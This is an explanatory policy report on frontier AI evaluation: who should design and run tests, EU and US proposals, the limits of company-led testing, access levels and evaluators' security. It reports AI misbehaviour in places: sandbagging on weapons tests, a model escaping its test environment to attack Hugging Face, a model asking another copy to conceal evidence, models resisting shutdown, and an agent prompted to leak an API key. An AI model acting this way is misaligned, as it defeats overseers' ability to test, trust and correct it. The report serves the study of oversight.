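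Scale has since made its proposal more modest in one respect. It still calls outside evaluators the "backbone" of the system, but it now wants government to choose the risks, interpret the results and decide what to do about them. Under this arrangement, a company like Scale would supply measurements for an audit that someone else conducts.

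## The case for dividing the work by type of test

Some writers would divide the work further than Scale AI proposes, assigning each type of test to the kind of body best placed to run it. They argue that asking whether governments or private firms should audit models is too broad, because testing whether a model can help make nerve gas has little in common with checking whether a company follows its own safety framework.

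For guidance, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit systems from industries with longer experience of audits. Eight are American: the certification of aircraft, the approval of medical software, the authorisation of radio devices, the audit of public companies' accounts, the monitoring of financial securities, and cybersecurity checks on nuclear plants, the electricity grid and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for auditing large online platforms. For each system, they identified who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

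### What governments delegate in other industries

Stein and colleagues found that governments do more of the work themselves when an audit is "critical". How critical an audit is depends on how badly a failure could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risk is, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. Governments also do more when a few firms dominate the industry, which keeps the number of audits manageable. Stein and colleagues had to estimate most of this indirectly, such as by judging the cost of verification by how invasive the tests are, and uncertainty partly by the share of technical standards still in draft.

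An attack on a nuclear plant's computers could be catastrophic, and auditors have to see restricted information about its defences. American government inspectors therefore collect the evidence alongside the plant's staff, and only public bodies judge it. A faulty radio device does little harm by comparison, and there are far too many kinds for officials to test each one. Private auditors therefore collect and judge the evidence, while the government sets the rules and checks the auditors. By Stein and colleagues' rough count, about eight federal employees do this work, compared with 1,800 in aviation.

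The electricity grid fits the pattern less well. Stein and colleagues rated the possible harm from a grid failure as catastrophic and the information as highly sensitive, much as they did for nuclear plants, yet private auditors do much of the checking. The main difference from nuclear plants seems to be that grid checks are cheap and follow settled standards. If so, a government can delegate audits of even a catastrophic risk once people agree on how to test for it, but such agreement is rare in frontier AI.

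Public bodies also tend to delegate auditing late. In aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, they spent years learning from information they had the power to demand, then wrote more standardised guidelines that let private auditors take over some of the work.

Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the nine systems works well, so a common arrangement isn't necessarily a good one. Aviation ranked second for government involvement, yet that didn't prevent the 737 MAX disasters. The ratings are also rough. The main text treats information about radio devices as less sensitive, while the appendix rates it as highly sensitive, citing export controls on avionics, the same reason it gives for aircraft.

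Stein and colleagues also could not settle how critical frontier AI is. Averaging all the factors they measured, they scored it between 1.7 and 2.86 on a scale of one to three. Financial securities scored 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, so frontier AI could be close to either. The lower figure reflected how few rules restricted the sharing of information about AI in 2024. It would probably be higher now, because Executive Order 14409 has since made the government's benchmarks of hacking ability classified.

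### The three steps

Stein and colleagues turned these comparisons into a procedure for governments. Officials first decide how critical a particular test is. They should let a developer choose its own auditor only if the risk is well understood and the test is standard. Officials then consider how many audits there will be and who has, or could soon acquire, the skills, staff and access to do them. Finally, they use the answers to choose among four kinds of auditor: a public body, a private auditor appointed by the government, a private auditor selected by the developer, or the developer's own staff.

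A private auditor that the government appoints has a reason to be thorough, because its next contract depends on the government, not the developer.

For frontier AI, the procedure gives public bodies a direct role in tests that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. Government-appointed experts and senior staff from the developer could work with them. There are few frontier developers, so a public body might manage the volume of tests, although Stein and colleagues think it would need hundreds of staff in a country the size of the United States.

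Private firms would audit governance and most aspects of security, where they can borrow mature methods from other industries. They would also run simple black-box benchmarks, which reveal little sensitive information and might improve through competition. The government would accredit these firms and penalise poor work.

### Who should write the tests

Whoever is best at writing a test may not be best at running it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways of getting tests written.

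| Who writes the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A state institute | Secure and independent, with access to classified information | Expensive; does little to build up outside evaluators |
| A state institute with contracted experts | Adds specialist skills and keeps access to classified information | Expensive; takes coordination |
| An outside group with a grant | Leaves room for experiment and for others to repeat the work | Harder to oversee; less accountable to the public |
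| The developer | Cheap, with a high level of expertise | Conflict of interest; harder to oversee |

The memo lists eight criteria for choosing among these routes, although its abstract refers to nine. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, the need for classified information, how urgently a test is needed, and whether the author has a strong incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the access it requires, its cost, the technical skill involved, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

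A government would first rule out any auditor without the necessary skill, clearance, access or money. It would then choose among the rest based on their speed, their independence and whether officials could detect a faulty test.

The best auditor can differ even for a single danger, such as biological weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues think a state institute should write any tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because writing them requires deep access to the model and possibly classified information. But a model could also help someone make a weapon by explaining published biology. To measure that, they would fund several outside groups to design human uplift studies, and perhaps require developers to write tests that others can verify.

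They recommend the same approach for black-box tests of cyber misuse, since plenty of the expertise is outside government and most of the necessary information isn't classified. The American government did the opposite in EO 14409, which told security agencies to write the hacking benchmarks.

Writing a test and running it are hard to separate completely. Evaluators often can't interpret a score without knowing the test's design in detail. Some tests also depend on trying one prompt after another on a particular model, so the people who write them need as much access to the model as the people who run them. A state institute that contracts out the writing of such tests has to share access it may have wanted to keep to itself.

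### One imagined release

If a developer were about to release a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work, find software flaws and work for days without supervision, a government following Stein and colleagues would have at least four subjects to assign.

Tests of weapons knowledge are the easiest to assign. The possible harm is enormous, nobody knows how large the risk is, and the results could themselves help a weapon-maker. The government already employs weapons scientists with security clearances. A state institute would therefore test a version of the model without safeguards and judge the results itself. A commercial service could run a black-box benchmark such as DualChem beforehand as a cheap screen.

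The first two steps give different answers for cyber attack. The harm could be severe, and a list of working attacks is very sensitive, but private security firms have much of the relevant skill. An accredited firm could run routine hacking exercises, and a state institute could take over if the model came close to being able to attack real infrastructure. Somebody would have to define "close" in advance, or the firm and the institute could each assume the other was responsible.

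It is harder to decide who should test for deception. No standard test exists, a mistaken all-clear could do great harm, and a thorough check requires reading the model's reasoning and perhaps examining its internals. All this makes the audit critical and suggests that a public body should do it. But governments have no secret knowledge of deception, and research evaluators such as Apollo have years of practice. The government could solve this by appointing and paying Apollo. Specialists would then do the work without the developer choosing them, whereas in OpenAI's embedded assessments the developer does choose.

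For information security, an accredited private firm would check how well the developer protects the model's weights from theft. This is the least convincing of the four assignments. Stein and colleagues call security audits of AI sensitive and make an exception for some of them. Their clearest example of public control is also a kind of security audit, that of nuclear cybersecurity. If a state institute has just found that the model could help someone build a weapon, it has nearly as much reason to inspect the developer's defences as to test the model.

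### Senator Cantwell's framework

On 7 October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a version of this division in a framework of six principles for regulating AI. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable standards for catastrophic risks, and a developer couldn't release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met them. Government and outside experts would both test models continuously.

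Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an anonymous committee aide on how the testing might be divided. For tests of whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon, the aide said, "you need national security expertise". The aide added that third parties might have the expertise to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

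The aide's examples assign tests by expertise alone. Stein and colleagues would add that the developer shouldn't choose the third party that runs a test as uncertain as one for deception. The framework is also some way from becoming law. It contains no legislative text, and the aide said enforcement, which could include civil or criminal penalties, was still to be negotiated.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed a more gradual division in August. The government would do the main checking itself and accredit private verifiers. In the final phase, it would assign one verifier to each area of risk. Officials in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity followed a similar sequence, learning the work before they delegated it.

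### The EU's two layers

European law already provides for both state and private evaluation, but it doesn't divide them by subject. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model itself. It may do so to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a "systemic risk", the EU's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. According to *Article 92*, the European Commission's guide to that article of the AI Act, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

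These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A further regulation, with rules on technical access, the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information, came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office began with formal requests for information and sent the first to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

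The rules for private evaluators are in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, written while officials were drafting the Code, Soder and Oueslati (2025) called mandatory outside assessment arguably the Code's most contentious measure. They wanted to exempt a developer only if it had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. Oueslati also worked on the comparison of nine industries and the memo on who should write tests, so the three works are not independent support for outside evaluation.

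The final Code, published in July 2025, made outside evaluation the norm for models with systemic risk. Signatories can skip this step if their model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

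Under this arrangement the developer finds an evaluator for every systemic risk, including weapons, and the AI Office can step in if it isn't satisfied. By Stein and colleagues' standard, this lets developers choose the evaluators for too many critical tests. But the AI Office has the legal power to demand access, which UK AISI and CAISI lack.

### Risks that cross the boundaries

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to assign to any one tester, because the OpenAI model had to escape its test environment first. Cantwell cited the incident at a hearing the following week. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she argued that federal agencies and the national laboratories must take the lead in testing. In an example her aide gave in October, third parties would test for escape, while EO 14409 assigns testing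 for hacking to the security agencies. A tester who looked for only one of these abilities could have missed how dangerous they were together.

Deception is a deeper problem because it can undermine every other test. If a model deliberately did badly on a weapons test, the state institute would wrongly conclude that it lacked dangerous abilities. Thurnherr and colleagues note that researchers have already prompted and trained models to hide particular abilities. The specialists most likely to notice would work for another organisation, perhaps without clearance to see the weapons results. The state institute would therefore need their findings on deception before it could trust its own weapons results.

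Two competent reports can also leave a gap between them. One evaluator might find that a model has dangerous knowledge but assume that its safeguards will hold, while another finds the safeguards weak but assumes that the model has no dangerous knowledge. Both reports would be accurate about what the evaluators tested, but the release would still be unsafe. One body has to combine the findings and take responsibility for the conclusion, as an IVO would under the FRONTIER Act even if it subcontracted part of the work.

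The work also has to happen in order, because an auditor can't judge whether a company's precautions are adequate without knowing what the model can do. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation on similar grounds, arguing that the evaluations, audits and other duties it lists form a sequence with prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state.

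### The burden on developers

When several testers audit a model, its developer faces several requests for access, secure equipment and staff time, often in the last few weeks before a launch. American developers already deal with states, the White House and their own industry's schemes, which Stiffler (2026) describes as separate and uncoordinated in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing, and he wants one federal law that overrides the others.

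A single law could still provide for several testers, so Londono's objection applies more to having many rule-makers than to dividing the tests. The government could also reduce the burden by arranging access for all the testers at once. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate with developers on behalf of outside evaluators, which would also make the evaluators less dependent on the companies.

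Some duplication is worthwhile, because a second evaluator who repeats a test can catch the first one's mistakes. ARI's plan for one verifier in each area of risk would save developers some work but make such mistakes harder to find. The tests can also save work for other companies. Soder and Oueslati point out that small businesses building products on a frontier model can rarely make its developer prove the model is safe. Without an outside assessment, each business has to test the model on its own or accept the risk.

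## The case for company-led testing, and the case against relying on tests at all

The proposals differ on which outsiders should examine frontier models, but all of them give outsiders a large role. Developers generally prefer a smaller one. They already run most of the tests, and they want to stay in charge and bring in outsiders where they think it helps. Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction object that the proposals are too lenient. In their view, testing each new model for danger lets companies keep building more powerful models until somebody finds a dangerous one.

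### Why developers want to stay in charge

A developer's staff know how they trained a model and what they changed between versions. They can test it throughout training, while outsiders usually start near the end. The staff also have to fix any problems found in testing. Testing in-house helps protect the developer's secrets, since any outsider who can see a model's weights or training methods might leak them or be hacked.

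The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, argues in a report on its members' use of outside assessors that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but can't replace it. Developers choose when to involve assessors and how deeply, and give them only the information they need for the job. The forum adds that few organisations can do such work, and that their results are hard to compare without common technical standards.

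The report gives outsiders three roles: checking the developer's own tests and reasoning (confirmation), examining the same safety claims by different methods (robustness), and adding expertise or staff to the developer's team (supplementation).

| Type of outside work | What the outsider does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: replication | Repeats the developer's tests, usually those with surprising results or scores near a danger threshold | Requires a nearly identical model and full instructions, which developers often can't share |
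| Confirmation: methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure what they should | Misses mistakes in how the developer ran them |
| Confirmation: holistic review | Follows the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the risk is acceptable | Relies on documents, which may differ from daily practice |
| Robustness: open-ended assessment | Tests the model with the assessor's own methods | Quality varies between assessors |
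| Robustness: adversarial testing | Attacks the safeguards as a criminal might | Misses attacks that the team doesn't think of |
| Supplementation | Designs specialist tests for the developer's own use | Doesn't usually check the developer's conclusions |

Suppose a developer reports that a model falls just short of a threshold for doing AI research on its own. An outsider who repeats the tests might find that small changes in wording push the score over the threshold. A methodology reviewer might ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such reviews early, while the developer can still change the tests.

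OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case where company-led testing made sense. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a criminal could train it further until it became highly capable in areas such as biology or hacking. Its staff did this training themselves to estimate the worst case. Few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and skills to run such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, who recommended improvements. It changed the training process in response, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

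For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also gave a panel of experts a version that would answer any request. They worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This is much quicker than a human uplift study, but it records experts' opinions about novices instead of novices' results.

Other outsiders tested GPT-5 with their own methods. Some tested versions with weaker safeguards, and some could read the raw chain of thought, which can reveal sandbagging that is not visible in the model's answers.

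### Companies marking their own work

The forum's approach is partly circular. The forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model close to one might also benefit from robustness testing. But developers rely largely on their own tests to judge how close a model is. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer may skip the outside check that would have caught the mistake.

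The forum would even let a developer's own staff carry out open-ended assessments, provided they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests. A separate internal team can catch errors, but it still works for the company that wants to release the model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though UK AISI couldn't properly test the repaired safeguards, and Transformer complained that the public was relying on "a private company grading its own homework".

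OpenAI's contracts also restrict what outsiders can reveal. According to excerpts that OpenAI published, its confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work an evaluator produces by using them. Evaluators need written approval before publishing, so one who found something alarming a week before launch would need the company's consent to warn the public. One excerpt exempts academic research on models that are already public, but by then a warning can't affect the launch.

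OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. METR (2026) disclosed in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Lawyers can check for confidential material, but a communications team's usual job is to protect a company's image. METR did have better access than it had for GPT-4, because it got the final version of the model and its raw chain of thought.

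A company that sets the terms of its own testing can also reinterpret its promises. OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. NPR quotes OpenAI's Lama Ahmad as saying that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims, but OpenAI largely decides which claims those are.

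Developers' knowledge is a good reason for them to run most of the tests, but not for them to control which doubts outsiders can investigate or publish. OpenAI has moved some way towards accepting this. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), it advised evaluators on test design, and in September it published principles that invite them to "challenge our assumptions". Constantin reports that the first task on OpenAI's list is to assess its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a company is managing an activity's risks adequately. It must also state its assumptions and the risks that remain. Assessors would check the evidence and whether staff had kept to the safety case's conditions.

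### Who should have to prove what

More honest or more independent tests wouldn't satisfy people who oppose the whole evaluation effort. These opponents point out that leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to prevent it. When experts can reasonably disagree about whether a research programme might kill everyone, the opponents argue, the people running it should have to show that it won't. The opponents want this shown before the system is built, since much of the danger may arise during development.

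Outside evaluation reverses this burden of proof. A company carries on by default, and someone else has to show that a particular model is dangerous. Charities and taxpayers pay for much of the search for that evidence, and the company gives up very little in return.

Testing also can't establish that a model is safe, as evaluators themselves acknowledge. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), wrote that its evaluations were "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety" and that it didn't aim to designate any system as "safe". It didn't guarantee that its feedback was accurate or accept responsibility for companies' release decisions. It described itself as "a secondary check" and said it was not a regulator. In a review of its first year, it added that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model's safety.

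A company can proceed when evaluators find nothing, even though the model may still be dangerous, and it can often proceed when they do find something, because few laws require anyone to act on the result. Opponents conclude that evaluations achieve little without a law against building or releasing dangerous systems, and that evaluators depend on others to get one passed.

They also think the work does harm by absorbing money and talented people that could go toward campaigning for that law. It may also reassure the public, since people could easily take an evaluator's silence about extinction to mean the problem isn't urgent. Evaluators who need a company's permission to test its models have a reason to stay quiet.

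Many who hold this view want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Until then, they want donors and researchers to focus on explaining the danger to legislators and the public, as campaign groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI do. Others accept the point about the burden of proof but want a milder law that would require developers to produce evidence that each model is safe.

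### The default when nobody knows

Part of this argument is out of date, because the EU's AI Office can now demand access to a model and restrict its sale, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. But the point about the burden of proof can hold even where there are laws, because a law can require an audit and still let the company release its model whatever the auditor concludes.

Suppose an evaluator spends three weeks testing a model and finds no sign that it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the law allows release unless someone proves danger, the developer can launch. With the same result, officials might decide that three weeks of testing isn't enough and ask for more if the law forbids release until someone shows that the risk is acceptable. The objection is therefore a good one against testing where release is allowed by default, but not against testing itself.

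The United States made a similar change to drug regulation in 1962. Before that, a company could sell a new medicine if the regulator didn't object within a set time. Companies now need the regulator's approval, and to get it they must show that the medicine is safe and effective. The regulator still relies on tests, most of which the manufacturer runs or pays for.

Most American plans for AI look more like the older drug rule. Neither the White House's voluntary framework nor the FRONTIER Act requires anyone's approval before a release. Senator Cantwell's framework is closer to the newer rule, because a covered model would have to pass an audit before release.

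Refusing models by default unless developers prove them safe would probably create more work for auditors, because someone other than the developers would have to judge the proof. Otherwise, the companies would again be assessing their own models.

Developers have started to accept parts of this argument, at least in public. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the council no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same month, goes further than most laws. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. However, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that they can easily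 be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

A company can also withdraw a default that it set for itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from commitments to pause, which came with the third version of its safety framework. A default of refusal would need to be in law to survive commercial pressure.

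Deciding how much proof to demand is harder. If a developer had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that its research couldn't lead to extinction, no existing test would be enough, and the rule would amount to a ban. Supporters of a ban would welcome that. Others would object that people would lose medicines and other benefits, much as critics of drug regulators complain about useful treatments kept off the market. A legislature could instead ask for weaker proof, or refuse release by default only for models above some level of danger. The second option would require someone to measure how dangerous each model is.

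### Why evaluators think any rule needs measurement

The AI Security Institute thinks independent tests push companies to work harder on safety, even if they can't certify a system as safe. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments had a role in setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A law banning models with such capabilities would need these thresholds and someone to test whether a model had crossed them.

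A government could enforce a ban based on computing power, such as a limit on the size of training runs, without most capability tests. But inspectors would have to find out how much computing power each company had used and whether it was hiding any, as auditors would at the higher AI Assurance Levels. Even a complete ban on superintelligence would therefore need a form of auditing.

Measurements can also help campaigners. The AI Safety Institute gave models 101 questions about microbiology and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Advocates of a ban themselves cite experiments in which models resisted being shut down. METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research worried people in the field. NPR reports that some people who fear AI will soon build more powerful AI by itself are calling for new regulation against it. Legislators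 may also find it easier to require an existing test than to create a regulator and rely on it to develop one.

These examples weaken the claim that evaluation draws attention away from regulation, but they don't settle whether evaluation is the best use of the money, because nobody has shown what donors would have achieved by spending it on campaigning instead. Evaluation can also give false reassurance, since an accurate report that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may lead people to relax just before a successor can. METR's Frontier Risk Report sensibly warned that the limits it found on AI agents would probably change within months.

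## Access and staff: which evaluators can do the work

An auditor of a frontier developer needs access to the developer's models and records and enough skilled staff to use that access, and in 2026 few evaluators have both.

### What each level of access can establish

In January 2024, outside testers of the leading models had little more than black-box access. They could send prompts and read whatever documents the developer chose to share. Casper and colleagues argued that month that this wasn't enough. They pointed out that a tester who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or from a separate filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

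Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, updated the comparison. Together the two papers give roughly this picture:

| What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do | What that can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Run question sets; attack the model by hand or by automated trial and error | That an ability or weakness exists, if some prompt brings it out |
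| Raw chain of thought and a version that doesn't refuse | Compare versions; read the reasoning behind a failure | Whether the model couldn't do a task or wouldn't |
| The probabilities of possible next words | Measure performance directly instead of by repeated sampling | A more precise score from fewer runs |
| The ability to train the model further | Try to bring out dormant abilities | What the model might do after someone modifies it |
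| Full internals | Run stronger automated attacks; study how the model represents ideas such as lying | Faults that prompting misses, and better evidence that a safeguard holds |
| Training and company records | Trace faults to data or decisions; check the developer's own tests | Whether the developer's account of the model is right |

Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question on toxins three times in ten. A black-box tester, who sees only the answers, must ask the question many times to estimate that rate, while a tester who sees the probabilities can read it from a single response. The drawback for developers is that the same probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and internal design.

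An evaluator with full access to a model's internals can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the answer, and a program can use those calculations to search for a jailbreak. If that search fails, the evaluator has better reason to trust the safeguards than after a week of failed attempts by hand.

Access has improved since 2024, but less than it first appears. In June 2026, METR got the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues would still class both as black-box access, because neither includes the model's internals. Deeper access, such as Goodfire has to OpenAI's models, is still unusual.

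*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access, the more limited kind, because black-box tests work on any type of model and provide concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice, which documents about it may not. That is a good reason to make black-box access the minimum for any audit, but not to limit auditors to it.

### Documents, records and staff

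Training records can change how evaluators interpret a test result. GPT-4 impressed researchers in 2023 by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the feat is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings. Outsiders couldn't check whether it did. Similarly, an evaluator who sees a model design a laboratory procedure can't tell without the training data whether the model worked it out or copied something very similar.

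Developers can share very different amounts of information about their own tests. At the low end, a company answers yes-or-no questions. OpenAI, for example, once attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. At the high end, the company hands over full reports and transcripts, so the evaluator can check for bad methods or selective reporting. Apollo Research worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed little deception partly because it recognised the tests, and Charnock and colleagues think fuller records would help to settle such doubts.

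METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why records of internal use matter too. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring was catching misbehaviour and the company was willing to share what it found. If the monitoring catches less misbehaviour by a later model, however, that model may be safer or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't distinguish between these explanations, because the evidence is in the company's internal systems.

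Busy company staff also have to take time to explain those systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to manage the evaluation, as companies in other industries do. This would save time, but a liaison could also steer evaluators away from the employees who could tell them the most.

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access for a minor update or a low-risk model, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change or when a release decision depends on the result. Like the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, theirs is circular, because someone has to judge the size of the jump before the deeper testing starts.

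### The developer's secrets and the evaluator's tests

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it may include them in the training data for its next model, and questions about weapons could be dangerous in themselves. Yet evaluators usually send their questions to a model on the developer's own computers, where the developer could see them. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

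Bucknall and colleagues use sets to describe the conflict. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs to know from the owner. If the two overlap, there is a privacy problem. The problem is *mutual* if P<sub>E</sub> (what the evaluator wants to hide) and R<sub>M</sub> (what the owner needs to know) also overlap. Model internals are often in the first overlap. The second can arise because the owner needs assurance that evaluators are staying within agreed limits. The simplest way to get it is to watch them work, which can reveal test questions the owner has no real need to see.

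A company that knows when its product is being tested can make it perform better only during the test. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, cars used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an official test, and cut emissions properly only then. An AI developer wouldn't need such a device, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep their prompts. An evaluator can't easily verify that promise. Bucknall and colleagues discuss several stronger protections:

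- A trusted intermediary could watch the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control.
- Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A developer might prove that the tested model is the one on sale without disclosing its weights. Existing proposals protect the developer and assume it can see the entire audit.
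- A secure enclave is a sealed area of a chip that could run the evaluator's questions on the developer's model without showing either side the other's data. In an early demonstration the method worked only for benchmarks, and the evaluator still learned the model's architecture.

Charnock and colleagues add that these tools need to become more efficient for very large models. For now, the intermediary looks like the most practical choice for sensitive tests, and a state institute could fill that role when it isn't the tester. An easier first step would be to give every model version a unique identifier, so that evaluators and customers know whether they are using the same version.

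Evaluators who keep their methods secret from a developer lose some of the developer's help. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model, the company said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give most of that help by sharing more about the model, without seeing the test. They accept that evaluators may then waste time rediscovering things the company already knows.

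### Testing without an invitation

Someone who tests a released model through an ordinary account often breaks the terms of use by trying to get dangerous answers from it. The company can close the account or, in principle, sue. Invited testers avoid this through what Bucknall and colleagues call a legal safe harbour, a set of limits within which the usual terms don't apply to them. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that developers extend this protection to anyone doing safety research in good faith and promise not to suspend their accounts.

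American law only partly protects uninvited testers. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research as computer crime. But companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and the policy fits a search for security holes better than a study of whether a model deceives people.

Companies reasonably worry that a criminal caught attacking a model would claim to be a researcher. A safe harbour could therefore require testers to report flaws privately first and keep dangerous outputs to themselves. Software companies have long had similar agreements with outside hackers, often paying them a reward. METR, which usually does the testing, benefited from such an agreement in 2026, when an independent researcher found a security flaw in its systems, reported it privately and received a bounty.

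### Keeping other people's secrets

An evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets that each developer wants kept from the others. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating that model see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor checks whether an organisation's security controls are well designed on a particular date.

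METR still had two security incidents within the next three months, which METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March a researcher with no access to sensitive models put an AI-written web application on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the application silently disabled its login. An attacker found the site and prompted an AI agent running there to reveal METR's API key, the password that lets software use a model. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of publicly available models.

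METR was slow to notice partly because its work involves huge amounts of text and many spurious error messages. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In May hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models attacked METR more systematically, using AI agents to look for weaknesses. At about the same time METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database mistakenly included some sensitive model outputs. METR took down the viewer's faulty connection after a tip-off about the hackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. The independent researcher later found the bug.

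METR believes nobody stole sensitive information in either incident. In March, its internal barriers ensured that the stolen key gave access only to public models. In May, it was lucky, because the attackers probed the faulty connection in passing and apparently missed the way in. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys.

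State institutes start with some security advantages. UK AISI makes job offers conditional on security clearance, and governments have secure buildings and long experience of guarding secrets. But they are also attractive targets, and UK AISI's hacking test in July showed that a state body can lose control of an experiment. Large accounting firms are used to keeping clients' secrets, but not to handling models with the safeguards removed. At a small evaluation company, as at METR, one careless researcher can expose the whole organisation.

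When evaluators work in the developer's offices on its equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does, most of the sensitive material stays where it already was. This protects the developer well, but it makes it much harder for the evaluators to keep their tests and notes from the company they are assessing. Evaluators also remember what they learn, and Charnock and colleagues warn that those who work for several companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another.

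### Who has the people and the money

| Body | Capacity in 2026, unless stated | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff; almost six times CAISI's funding | Government pay; needs developers' consent |
| CAISI | About $15 million; less than a third of UK AISI's staff | Small budget; little influence over decisions |
| EU AI Office | About 40 people in its safety unit | Legal powers that outstrip its staff |
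| METR | 25 technical staff; about $71 million in new commitments | Competes with developers for researchers |
| Irregular | $80 million raised from investors in 2025 | Takes the work that clients pay for |

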